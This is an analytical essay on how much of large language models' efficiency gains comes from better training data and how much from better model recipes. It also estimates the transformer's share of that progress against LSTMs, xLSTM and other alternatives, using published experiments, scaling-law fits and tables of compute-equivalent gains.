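Statistical models of past systems do not separate better data from better model recipes, because their year term combines the effects of all improvements. A discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows how hard it is to separate the two afterwards, since either could explain the published results it considers. A commenter points out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter presents this as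 a large efficiency gain achieved without distillation or synthetic data. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replies that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much book text, so ordinary data could account for the gap.

Byrnes also argues that better training data improves perplexity on a fixed text only slightly but raises benchmark scores much more. If he is right, better data explains little of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure, which comes from perplexity, and much more of the gains that analysts infer from benchmark scores.

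### More text, better text and generated text

Training on more text normally counts as using more compute, so a larger corpus improves efficiency only when the developer would otherwise have to repeat text. OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit, has about 9 billion tokens. FineWeb has 15 trillion, drawn from 96 snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*).

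At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. A run of 4 × 10^20 FLOP would need four passes through it, and a run of 10^23 FLOP would need 64. Earlier research found that the benefit of repetition falls off after about four passes. The advantage of a larger corpus over OpenWebText is therefore close to zero in small experiments and grows with scale.

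Filtering, by contrast, discards text to raise the average quality of what remains, so a model learns more from each token but has fewer unique tokens to learn from.

Synthetic data is text that an AI system generates. Distillation similarly trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, and can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher's own training is included, the total is slightly more than the compute for the teacher alone, so distillation saves compute only when the developer already has the teacher or uses it to train many smaller models.

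Generated data is also hard to classify as either data or algorithms. One of Byrnes's commenters would count it as algorithmic progress, since better synthetic data comes from better algorithms. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so there were no outside game records to credit. An analyst who counts generated text as data will attribute a larger share of progress to data than one who follows the commenter, even if they agree on every measurement.

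### The case that data explains most of the progress

Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge argued in 2025 that developers had moved from largely uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well. As evidence of the money involved, he cited Surge AI, a training data supplier with more than $1 billion in revenue. He also cited the Phi series of small models, which did well after training largely on synthetic text.

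The argument is appealing partly because the changes in model design look too small to explain the gains. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture of experts and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but it is hard to see how these could together produce a millionfold gain.

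This argument works by elimination, but better data is not the only remaining explanation. Gains that grow with scale could explain some of the gap, and the tenfold rate could be too high. Spending on data shows that developers expect better data to help, but not how much compute it saves. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

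### Patel and Han's grid

A direct test is to train old and new model recipes on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, giving 49 combinations of recipe and corpus. They trained models with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

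The recipes differ in their optimizers, position encodings, normalization, activation functions and weight initialization, among other things. The later corpora draw on far more of the web and use more elaborate filters, some of which are classifiers trained to predict which text will improve a model's performance.

At 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 from six years of better data and 3.7 from six years of better recipes. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data is 1.9 times as large as the gain from recipes. Their own figure of 3.24 is the ratio of the two multipliers. If the two gains multiplied together, data would account for 66% of the combined logarithmic gain.

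Patel and Han conclude that the gains from better recipes and better data are mostly independent. In a grid of results at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, an additive model with one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores.

### Testing the claim of independence

Patel and Han also report that recipes and data together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year. Over six years that is about 15-fold, only a third of what the separate gains imply:

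| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both together, as measured | 15 | 1.57 |

Dividing the 15-fold gain between data and recipes requires knowing which recipe Patel and Han used to measure the gain from data, and which corpus they used to measure the gain from recipes. They do not say, although one remark suggests that they compared recipes on FineWeb-Edu, a later corpus of educational web pages. The shares below are new calculations for the two simplest possibilities and do not come from their post.

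| Version of the other factor | Data's log share if added first | Data's log share if added last | Data's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92% | 52% | 72% |
| 2025 | 52% | 92% | 72% |

In the first row, new data gives the 2019 recipe a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then adds only a 1.25-fold gain. The two improvements overlap, perhaps because each helps a model with the same easy questions. In the second row, the new recipe gives a 1.25-fold gain on old data but a 3.7-fold gain on new data, so the two improvements work better together. The same published numbers could therefore mean that data and recipes are either substitutes or complements.

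The Shapley share is 72% in both cases because it averages the two orders. With two contributors it can be written as

data's share = 1/2 + ln(12.0/3.7) / (2 × ln(joint gain))

A joint gain of 15 gives 72%, and a joint gain of 44 gives 66%. Uncertainty about the interaction therefore changes the average little, though it greatly affects estimates of what new data would do for an old recipe.

Patel and Han may instead have compared datasets using the oldest recipe and recipes using the newest data. The two gains would then be consecutive steps from the 2019 system to the 2025 one, and their product would equal the joint gain. The product differs from the joint gain by a factor of three, so this reading works only if noise or the method of converting scores into compute explains the gap. FineWeb-Edu is also not the newest corpus in the grid, so the real design may not match any of these simple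 cases.

The 88% figure does not rule out a large interaction. In the first row of the table, the gains are 1 for the old system, 3.7 for the new recipe alone, 12 for the new data alone and 15 for both. Multiplying the two separate gains gives about three times the joint gain, yet an additive model fitted to the logarithms of the four gains would explain 94% of their variance. Most of that variance comes from the large difference between old and new data, so even a large interaction leaves little variance unexplained.

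Even if the score gains from a new recipe and new data add up exactly, the equivalent compute gains may not multiply. An analyst converts a score into a compute gain by estimating how much more compute the old system would need to reach it. Suppose the old system gains 2 points with 4 times the compute, 4 points with 10 times and 6 points with 16 times, because scores rise faster once a model gets beyond guessing. If the new recipe adds 2 points, the new data adds 4 and both together add 6, the separate compute gains are 4 times and 10 times, but the joint gain is 16 times rather than 40. Near the top of a benchmark, where each further point requires a larger multiple of compute, the joint gain would exceed the product. Additive score gains imply multiplicative compute gains only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

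### How far the grid's result extends

Patel and Han acknowledge that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, and they ran several random seeds to narrow their estimates. Even so, an unexpectedly high or low score in one cell of the grid could be due to an interaction or to chance.

The benchmark may also favour newer data. Filters that select educational text, or text that raised test scores in earlier experiments, should help most on multiple-choice questions. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, show how much the measure can matter. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, always drawn from the same corpus but chosen in different ways:

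| Selection of text | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep the highest-ranked documents | 46.1 | 46.0 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25. With the same recipe and compute, the best data selection beats the worst by 17.5 points on MMLU but by only 4.4 on the broader average. An analyst who looked only at MMLU would attribute a much larger gain to data than one who used the broader average.

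Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their 3.7 for model recipes excludes the largest known change of architecture. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, the modern transformer's gain over an LSTM at 10^19 FLOP is about 50 or 220, depending on the direction of the comparison. Those gains are measured in loss and are not directly comparable with Patel and Han's 12.0 for data, but recipes might well have had the larger share if the grid had begun with LSTMs.

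Even since 2019, recipes may have improved faster than the grid suggests. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a set loss as quickly as possible. With data and model size fixed, he finds that algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 1.24-fold for Patel and Han's recipes. Six years at 1.6-fold would give a factor of 17, more than Patel and Han's gain from data. But the contest began only in 2024, and its entrants tune everything for one small model and one dataset. Published recipes have to work for much larger models, so the lower rate is probably closer to what a typical developer gained.

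Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was making large training runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow to finish. Normalization, better starting values and FlashAttention help prevent these problems. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure the benefit of avoiding a failure that occurs only at 10^25 FLOP.

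They also did not test synthetic data, whose value they consider a crucial question because filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. If generated text cannot extend the supply, the main source of progress they identify would stall, although they have no particular reason to expect that. Ryan Greenblatt, whom they cite, notes that automated researchers could find many data improvements simply by training models on different text and comparing the results. Data progress might therefore speed up once AI systems do the research.

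### Filtering at larger scales

Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. A small model uses some of its limited capacity on poor text, while a large one can fit poor text and still learn from good text. Patel and Han cite experiments by Mohri and colleagues on which dataset gives the lowest loss when compute is not a constraint.

Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The lightest filter kept 50% of the text, and the strictest, which reproduces a corpus called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and measured the average loss on three other collections of text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low, but it eventually gave the best results for models with 330 million parameters or more.

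Mohri and colleagues mixed documents with their words in random order into the training data. This made the smallest model worse, but with enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample. They suggest that a shuffled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words are related. They expect false statements to do real harm, but when they searched Common Crawl for text related to exam questions, they found at least ten times as many documents that supported the right answer as documents that contradicted it.

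The advantage of filtering lasts longer when there is more text to choose from. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered corpus, after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and predicted that unfiltered text would win at about 10^30 FLOP. That is roughly 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest current training runs, and the pool of text is 24,000 times as large as any they tested. Their result supports a compute-equivalent gain from filtering that eventually falls below 1 for a fixed pool of text, but their projection implies that filtering all of Common Crawl still helps at the scale of today's largest training runs.

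Fang and colleagues found stronger support for filtering using a different comparison. They fixed the total number of training tokens and compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, which is ten times as large. The smaller, more strictly filtered corpus gave better results at every budget they report, up to 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that largest run took about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times the largest budget in Patel and Han's grid.

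The result depended on changing the recipe to suit the data. Weight decay is a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages it from memorising its training text. With the usual setting, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline gave an average benchmark score of 0.489, and doubling the weight decay raised this to 0.523. The same change slightly lowered the score, from 0.550 to 0.547, for a single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text. Data and recipe therefore interact, and keeping weight decay at its usual setting would have understated the value of the repeated corpus.

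The two papers are compatible. Fang and colleagues agree that the looser corpus would probably do better if data were much scarcer than compute, which is the situation Mohri and colleagues created. Forethought cites the Mohri paper as evidence that some improvements shrink as compute grows, whereas the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers increases.

Developers can vary how often a model sees a document instead of only keeping or discarding it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source Marin project sorts its text into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments and fitted a regression to predict benchmark performance from how often a model sees each group. Some text is worth repeating many times, and low-quality text is still included because models will encounter messy text in use.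 At large scale, this weighting could preserve more of the benefit of selection than a strict filter does. The gain from data is then partly due to compute, since the weights come from these training runs.

None of this gives a reliable figure for data's gain at the scale of leading models. The part of Patel and Han's 12.0 that comes from strict filtering should shrink with scale. But their experiments were probably too small to run out of 2019 text, so the 12.0 includes little or none of the benefit of a larger corpus, and that benefit grows with scale. A developer with 10^23 FLOP and only OpenWebText would have too little text to use that compute well, whatever the model recipe.

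### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes estimates each contribution by listing what changed and checking whether the factors together account for an observed saving. He separates improvements to the core learning algorithm from methods that make long contexts practical, optimizations for particular hardware, better data, and changes, such as reinforcement learning, that he does not think can be expressed as efficiency. He thinks improvements to the core algorithm, excluding the transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 for tricks they did not test. The annual rate is close to Patel and Han's 24% for recipes, though he estimated it months earlier and without experiments.

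As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a saving of roughly 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this division, to which the table adds log shares:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
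| Better learning algorithm | 5 | 25% |
| Optimization for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

Data accounts for 56% of what remains after excluding hardware and the optimizations for it, compared with 66% to 72% in Patel and Han's experiment. Data has the larger share in both, but the agreement is weak support because Byrnes did not measure the factor of 8 for data. He chose it as a plausible way to reach 600, reasoning that nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset curated far more carefully than the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2. He says he did not check the division in detail.

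The factors must multiply to 600, so an error in one changes the others. Commenters doubted an earlier, much larger estimate for hardware optimization. One pointed out that the fraction of a chip's peak speed that large training runs achieve had varied by less than a factor of two since 2019. If the hardware optimization factor were 1.25 instead of 2.5, the missing factor of 2 would have to go to data or to the learning algorithm. Data's share of those two would be 63% if the whole factor went to data and 47% if it went to the algorithm.

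## The transformer's share under different conventions

Patel and Han's experiment does not cover the switch to the transformer. Published estimates of the gain from that switch range from 7-fold to 352-fold. Researchers measured these gains against different older methods, on different tasks and at different amounts of compute, and divided them by different totals.

### One constant factor for every transformer

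Ho and colleagues added one term to their statistical model of past systems. For a transformer, the predicted loss becomes

L = k·(A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β)

For every other kind of model, k is 1. Fitting this equation to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs, gave a k of about 0.954 for transformers. A transformer's loss is therefore typically 4.6% lower than a non-transformer's with the same date, number of parameters and number of training tokens.

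To convert this into compute, they calculated how far they could shrink a transformer and its training set before the transformer lost its advantage. Across 100 resampled versions of the data, the median compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

A 4.6% cut in loss corresponds to a compute gain this large only because the fitted curve is very flat, with a tenfold increase in compute lowering loss by only about 5%. If loss fell with the exponent of 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues found for transformers, the same cut would correspond to a gain of only about 2.7 times.

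The equation also keeps the gain nearly constant across scales, because k is constant and both kinds of model have the same exponents. The estimated gain is 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 7 or 15, depending on the direction of the comparison. The near-constant gain is built into Ho and colleagues' equation, so it is not evidence against a gain that grows with compute.

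If the true gain did grow, the growth would most likely show up in the yearly trend instead, because training runs grew steadily over the same years. The published coefficients suggest that the data cannot separate the two effects. Giving the transformer its own term should make the rest of progress look slower, but in the published coefficients it shortens the implied halving time from about 8.7 months to 5.7. Both figures have wide margins of error, so the apparent speed-up is probably noise. The estimated gain also depends on the choice of equation. Most of the ten best versions gave gains close to 7, but one gave a notably larger gain.

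### Estimates from machine translation

Machine translation had standard tests before the transformer appeared, which makes direct comparisons possible. The usual score is BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation's wording matches that of human translations.

Hernandez and Brown estimated how much compute a transformer needed to match earlier systems at translating English into French. Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller of the two original transformers matched it a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP:

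(4.0 × 10^19) / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

The same calculation gives the transformer only a 9-fold gain over GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016. Training GNMT took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and the larger transformer matched it 68% of the way through a training run of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers had greatly improved recurrent translation systems, partly by adding attention, so the 61-fold gain includes two years of progress that came before the transformer.

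Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain for language modelling, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute. Gundlach and colleagues greatly understate this difference because they attribute a 60-fold gain to Ho and colleagues, who only quote the figure of 61 from Hernandez and Brown as an example.

Sanderson and colleagues derived their 20- to 50-fold estimate from a table of translation results published by Vaswani and colleagues. Both ends of the range compare the transformer with ConvS2S, which is a convolutional network and not a recurrent one. The comparison also uses ensembles, which combine the predictions of eight separately trained copies and so take eight times the compute of one. The same table allows comparisons with single models:

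| Earlier system | Compute relative to the smaller transformer, English to German | Compute relative to the larger transformer, English to French |
|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S, eight copies | 23 | 52 |
| ConvS2S, one copy | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| GNMT | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Mixture of experts | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The transformer scored higher than every system listed, so it would have needed less compute to match them. The single-model ratios are therefore lower bounds on the gain. The ensemble ratios could be too high, since training eight copies may not be the most compute-efficient way to improve an old system.

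Vaswani and colleagues also estimated the compute behind these figures in an unusual way, multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU. This method overstates the operations used by a network that leaves the chips partly idle. The translation estimates may therefore include some of the transformer's advantage in hardware use. Gundlach and colleagues instead counted operations directly.

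### The gains as log shares

The table gives each gain as a log share of two totals, 22,000 from Ho and colleagues and 3,360 from Gundlach and colleagues. For the translation studies, the reference compute is the amount the older system used.

| Source | Older method | Measure | Reference compute (FLOP) | Gain | Share of 22,000 | Share of 3,360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | Non-transformers of the same date | Perplexity | 10^25 | 3.3 | 12% | 15% |
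| Ho and colleagues, median | Same | Perplexity | 10^25 | 7.2 | 20% | 24% |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | Same | Perplexity | 10^25 | 45.7 | 38% | 47% |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT (2016) | BLEU | 1.4 × 10^20 | 9 | 22% | 27% |
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq (2014) | BLEU | 4 × 10^19 | 61 | 41% | 51% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | ConvS2S ensembles (2017) | BLEU | 8 × 10^19 to 1.2 × 10^21 | 20–50 | 30–39% | 37–48% |
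| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 | Standard LSTM | Loss on web text | About 2 × 10^18 | 77 | 43% | 53% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 | Standard LSTM | Loss on web text | 1.3 × 10^22 | 352 | 59% | 72% |

Five of these shares use a gain and a total from the same study: 12%, 20% and 38% from Ho and colleagues, and 53% and 72% from Gundlach and colleagues. The 53% still mixes dates, because it is a gain at 2017 compute divided by a total at 2023 compute. The other shares put the gains on a common scale, but their gains and totals come from different studies. For example, the 41% is a gain in translation divided by a total for predicting text.

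The two published shares, 20% and 72%, differ because both the gain and the total differ. If the total changes first, from 22,000 to 3,360, the share rises by about 5 percentage points, and changing the gain then adds 48. In the other order, the gain adds 39 points and the total adds 14. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 43 points for the gain and 9 for the total.

Much of the difference between the totals comes from convention. Gundlach and colleagues left better tokenizers (a factor of 1.68) and better data (a factor of up to 3) out of their total of 3,360 because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000 and lower the transformer's share from 72% to 60%, almost the same as its share of the 22,000 total.

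Uncertainty in the total affects the transformer's share differently in the two studies. Ho and colleagues' total could lie anywhere from about 300 to nearly nine million, and that range alone would put the share of a 7.2-fold gain between 35% and 12%. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 includes the transformer's 352-fold gain as a factor, so an error in the gain changes both numbers in the division and partly cancels out. When they varied the slope of the LSTM curve, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the transformer's share would range only from 64% to 78%. If the total were fixed at 22,000, the same changes in slope would move the share between 39% and 82%.

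### Convention and evidence

The choice of convention also explains much of the spread in the gains. Using GNMT instead of Seq2Seq as the older method reduces one gain from 61 to 9. Using single models instead of ensembles reduces Sanderson and colleagues' range to between about 3 and 7. Gundlach and colleagues' gain falls from 352 at 2023 compute to 77 at 2017 compute, and is between 7 and 15 at 10^16 FLOP, where they trained both kinds of model.

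This does not remove the disagreement. About 80% of the models in Ho and colleagues' data with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the logarithmic midpoint of that range is about 6 × 10^19. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the Retro transformer give a backward gain of about 60 and a forward gain of about 240. Both are well above 28, the upper end of Ho and colleagues' interval at 10^22 FLOP.

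The two studies also disagree about the difference in loss at 10^16 FLOP, where no extrapolation is needed. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the modern transformer's total loss at this scale is 4.70 and the LSTM's is 5.26, a difference of 11%. Ho and colleagues found a difference of 4.6%. The similarity of the multipliers at this scale, 7.2 in one study and 7 to 15 in the other, is therefore partly a coincidence, because a larger difference in loss on a steeper curve can correspond to the same amount of compute as a smaller difference on a flatter curve.

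The disagreement may arise because the yearly trend absorbed part of the transformer's gain in the historical data, or because the small LSTMs in the experiments were worse than the recurrent networks that researchers chose to publish. The two studies also compare the transformer with different older methods. Ho and colleagues' non-transformers include state-space models and other designs more recent than the LSTM, and their equation compares each transformer with models of the same date. Gundlach and colleagues held the older method fixed at a design available in 2012. Part of the gap is therefore a difference of convention, but no one has measured how much.

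### Alternatives available in 2017 and 2018

Many readers will take the transformer's share to mean how much progress the field would have lost without it. That loss depends on what researchers would have used instead, which would not necessarily have been a standard LSTM.

ConvS2S was one candidate. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* introduced it in May 2017, a month before the transformer appeared. ConvS2S beat GNMT by about 0.5 BLEU at English-to-German translation and by 1.6 at English-to-French when both used the same training objective. Like a transformer, it processes all positions in a text at once, so developers would have kept parallel training. But each layer connects only nearby words, so the number of steps needed to relate two words grows with the distance between them. Attention relates any two words in a single step.

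Recurrent networks also had room to improve. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) combined a recurrent translation model with techniques that had accompanied the newer architectures. The resulting model, RNMT+, had a slightly higher average BLEU score on English-to-French translation than the larger transformer, with a comparable number of parameters and fewer operations per example.

Training compute depends on both the operations per example and the number of examples, so fewer operations per example may not mean less compute overall. RNMT+ also trained on 32 GPUs, while the transformer used 16. Even so, the result suggests that much of the transformer's early lead on this task came from techniques that a recurrent network could adopt. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which are trained on much longer passages than the single sentences used in translation.

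### Scaling of newer recurrent networks

Beck and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison of slopes. They trained transformers and xLSTMs with several fixed ratios of training tokens to parameters and fitted the law L = λ·C^(−η) to each series:

| Exponent η | 22 tokens per parameter | 44 tokens | 110 tokens | 220 tokens | 550 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
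| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The transformer has a slightly steeper slope at every ratio, although xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute throughout the tested range. If the largest slope difference in the table persisted, the transformer would gain on xLSTM by a factor of about 1.5 in compute for every thousandfold increase in scale, compared with 7 or 15 against the standard LSTM. A transformer might therefore overtake xLSTM in a large enough training run, but its advantage would grow slowly.

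These exponents are not directly comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' 0.093 and 0.067, because Beck and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss. Without that subtraction, Gundlach and colleagues' curves would have exponents of about 0.033 for the transformer and 0.031 for the LSTM over roughly the same range of compute. That gap is as small as the one between the transformer and xLSTM, so similar exponents alone do not show that xLSTM scales well.

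The case for xLSTM rests on its losses as well as its slope. A recurrent network that matched the transformer at 3 × 10^18 FLOP but had the LSTM's underlying slope would have a loss nearly 8% higher than the transformer's by 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The exponents in the table imply that xLSTM's loss rises only 1% to 3% relative to the transformer's over the same range, so its underlying slope seems much closer to the transformer's than to the old LSTM's.

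Three of the five authors are affiliated with NXAI, which publishes software for training xLSTM, and the paper compares losses, not performance on practical tasks. But other researchers have also found that alternatives to attention can scale well. According to *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), Shen and colleagues tested several architectures whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and found that models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters scaled in broadly the same way as transformers.

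*M²RNN* (2026) suggests that the LSTM performs poorly because its memory is too small. An LSTM stores its memory of the text as a list of numbers, while many newer recurrent networks use a matrix, which holds far more information for the same number of parameters. For example, a list of 1,024 numbers is 64 times smaller than a matrix with 256 rows and 256 columns. Giving an LSTM's list as many numbers as that matrix is impractical, because each set of recurrent connections in an LSTM has a weight for every pair of numbers in the list. With 65,536 numbers, each set would need more than four billion weights.

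*ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train variants of the LSTM and a related network, the GRU, in parallel. The resulting 7-billion-parameter models performed competitively with modern language models. However, they kept the overall structure of a transformer, replacing only its attention layers, and borrowed components from Mamba, a recent state-space model that reads text in order with a simpler, linear update to its memory. Results at one model size do not establish a scaling law, but they suggest that some of the 352-fold gain belongs to the layers around attention rather than to attention itself.

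All of these networks came after the transformer and use ideas from it. The matrix memory in *M²RNN*, for instance, resembles that of linear attention, a variant of the transformer's attention that needs less compute. Their success shows that recurrent networks can compete at scale, but not that researchers would have developed such networks by 2023 without the transformer.

### Context length and hardware

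The length of the text affects how well each architecture performs and how much compute it needs. In a recurrent network, information from the first of 1,000 words has to persist through about 1,000 updates to reach the last, whereas in a transformer it can get there in one step. Tests on short passages, such as those of Gundlach and colleagues, may therefore miss an advantage of attention.

The compute that attention needs grows faster than the length of the text. Vaswani and colleagues give the compute for an attention layer as proportional to n²·d and that for a recurrent layer as proportional to n·d², where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is the number of values that represent each token. Ignoring constant factors, attention takes half as much compute as recurrence with 128 tokens and 256 values per token, but twice as much with 8,192 tokens and 4,096 values. The 6ND rule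 that Ho and colleagues used to count compute leaves out the part of attention's compute that grows with n².

Beck and colleagues counted all the compute used by attention. With longer texts, the best transformer for a given compute budget became markedly smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size. For both architectures, the best models fell close to the same line relating loss to size. This suggests that xLSTM's advantage at 8,192 tokens comes mainly from fitting more parameters into the same budget. The advantage would probably be smaller with shorter texts.

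Operation counts also leave out how fast a chip can perform the operations. Suppose an LSTM uses 10% of a chip's capacity and a transformer uses 40%. A 7.2-fold reduction in operations then becomes a 29-fold reduction in chip time. Chip time is more relevant to a developer with a fixed number of chips and a few months to train a model. No one has measured how much these gains in chip use add up to across the history of language models, so there is no total from which to calculate the transformer's share.

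Newer recurrent networks have reduced this advantage by training in parallel, and they can be faster to run. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM produced its first token in 30% to 50% less time than a transformer of the same size. An analyst who measured progress by the cost of running models on long texts could therefore find that the transformer contributed less, or even negatively, relative to xLSTM.

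### Never invented, or invented later

If no one had ever invented the transformer, its absence would have had very different costs by 2023 under different assumptions about its replacement:

| What developers would have used instead | Gain lost | Share of 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard LSTM | 352 | 59% |
| Non-transformers like those in Ho and colleagues' data | 7.2 | 20% |
| A network as good as xLSTM | Less than 1 | None |

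The top row assumes that research on alternatives would have stopped, which is unlikely. The middle row uses networks that researchers built, but most of the field turned to transformers after 2017. With more interest and funding, the alternatives might have improved faster, in which case 7.2 would be too high. The bottom row assumes that researchers would have come up with every idea behind xLSTM in time without the transformer, and it applies only to long texts.

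More plausibly, someone else would have invented the transformer later. By 2017, attention was already standard in translation systems, almost always combined with a recurrent network, though a few researchers had used it alone. Residual connections and layer normalization, two other important components, also existed. Vaswani and colleagues combined these ideas and removed the recurrence. Other researchers could have done the same, but there is no good way to estimate how long they would have taken.

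Suppose the transformer had appeared in 2020 instead of 2017, and researchers had caught up with the real world by 2023. The methods available in 2023 would have been the same, so the transformer's share of progress over the whole period, measured against this alternative, would be zero. In the years before researchers caught up, however, every training run would have needed more compute or produced a worse model.

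A gain can also be expressed as the time other improvements would take to match it. If a gain of 7.2 equals nearly two years of other progress, a gain of 352 equals between five and six years at the same rate. Both conversions assume that other progress would have continued at the same pace without the transformer. It might have been slower, because many later improvements were refinements of transformers, and developers might have had less reason to pay for much larger training runs.
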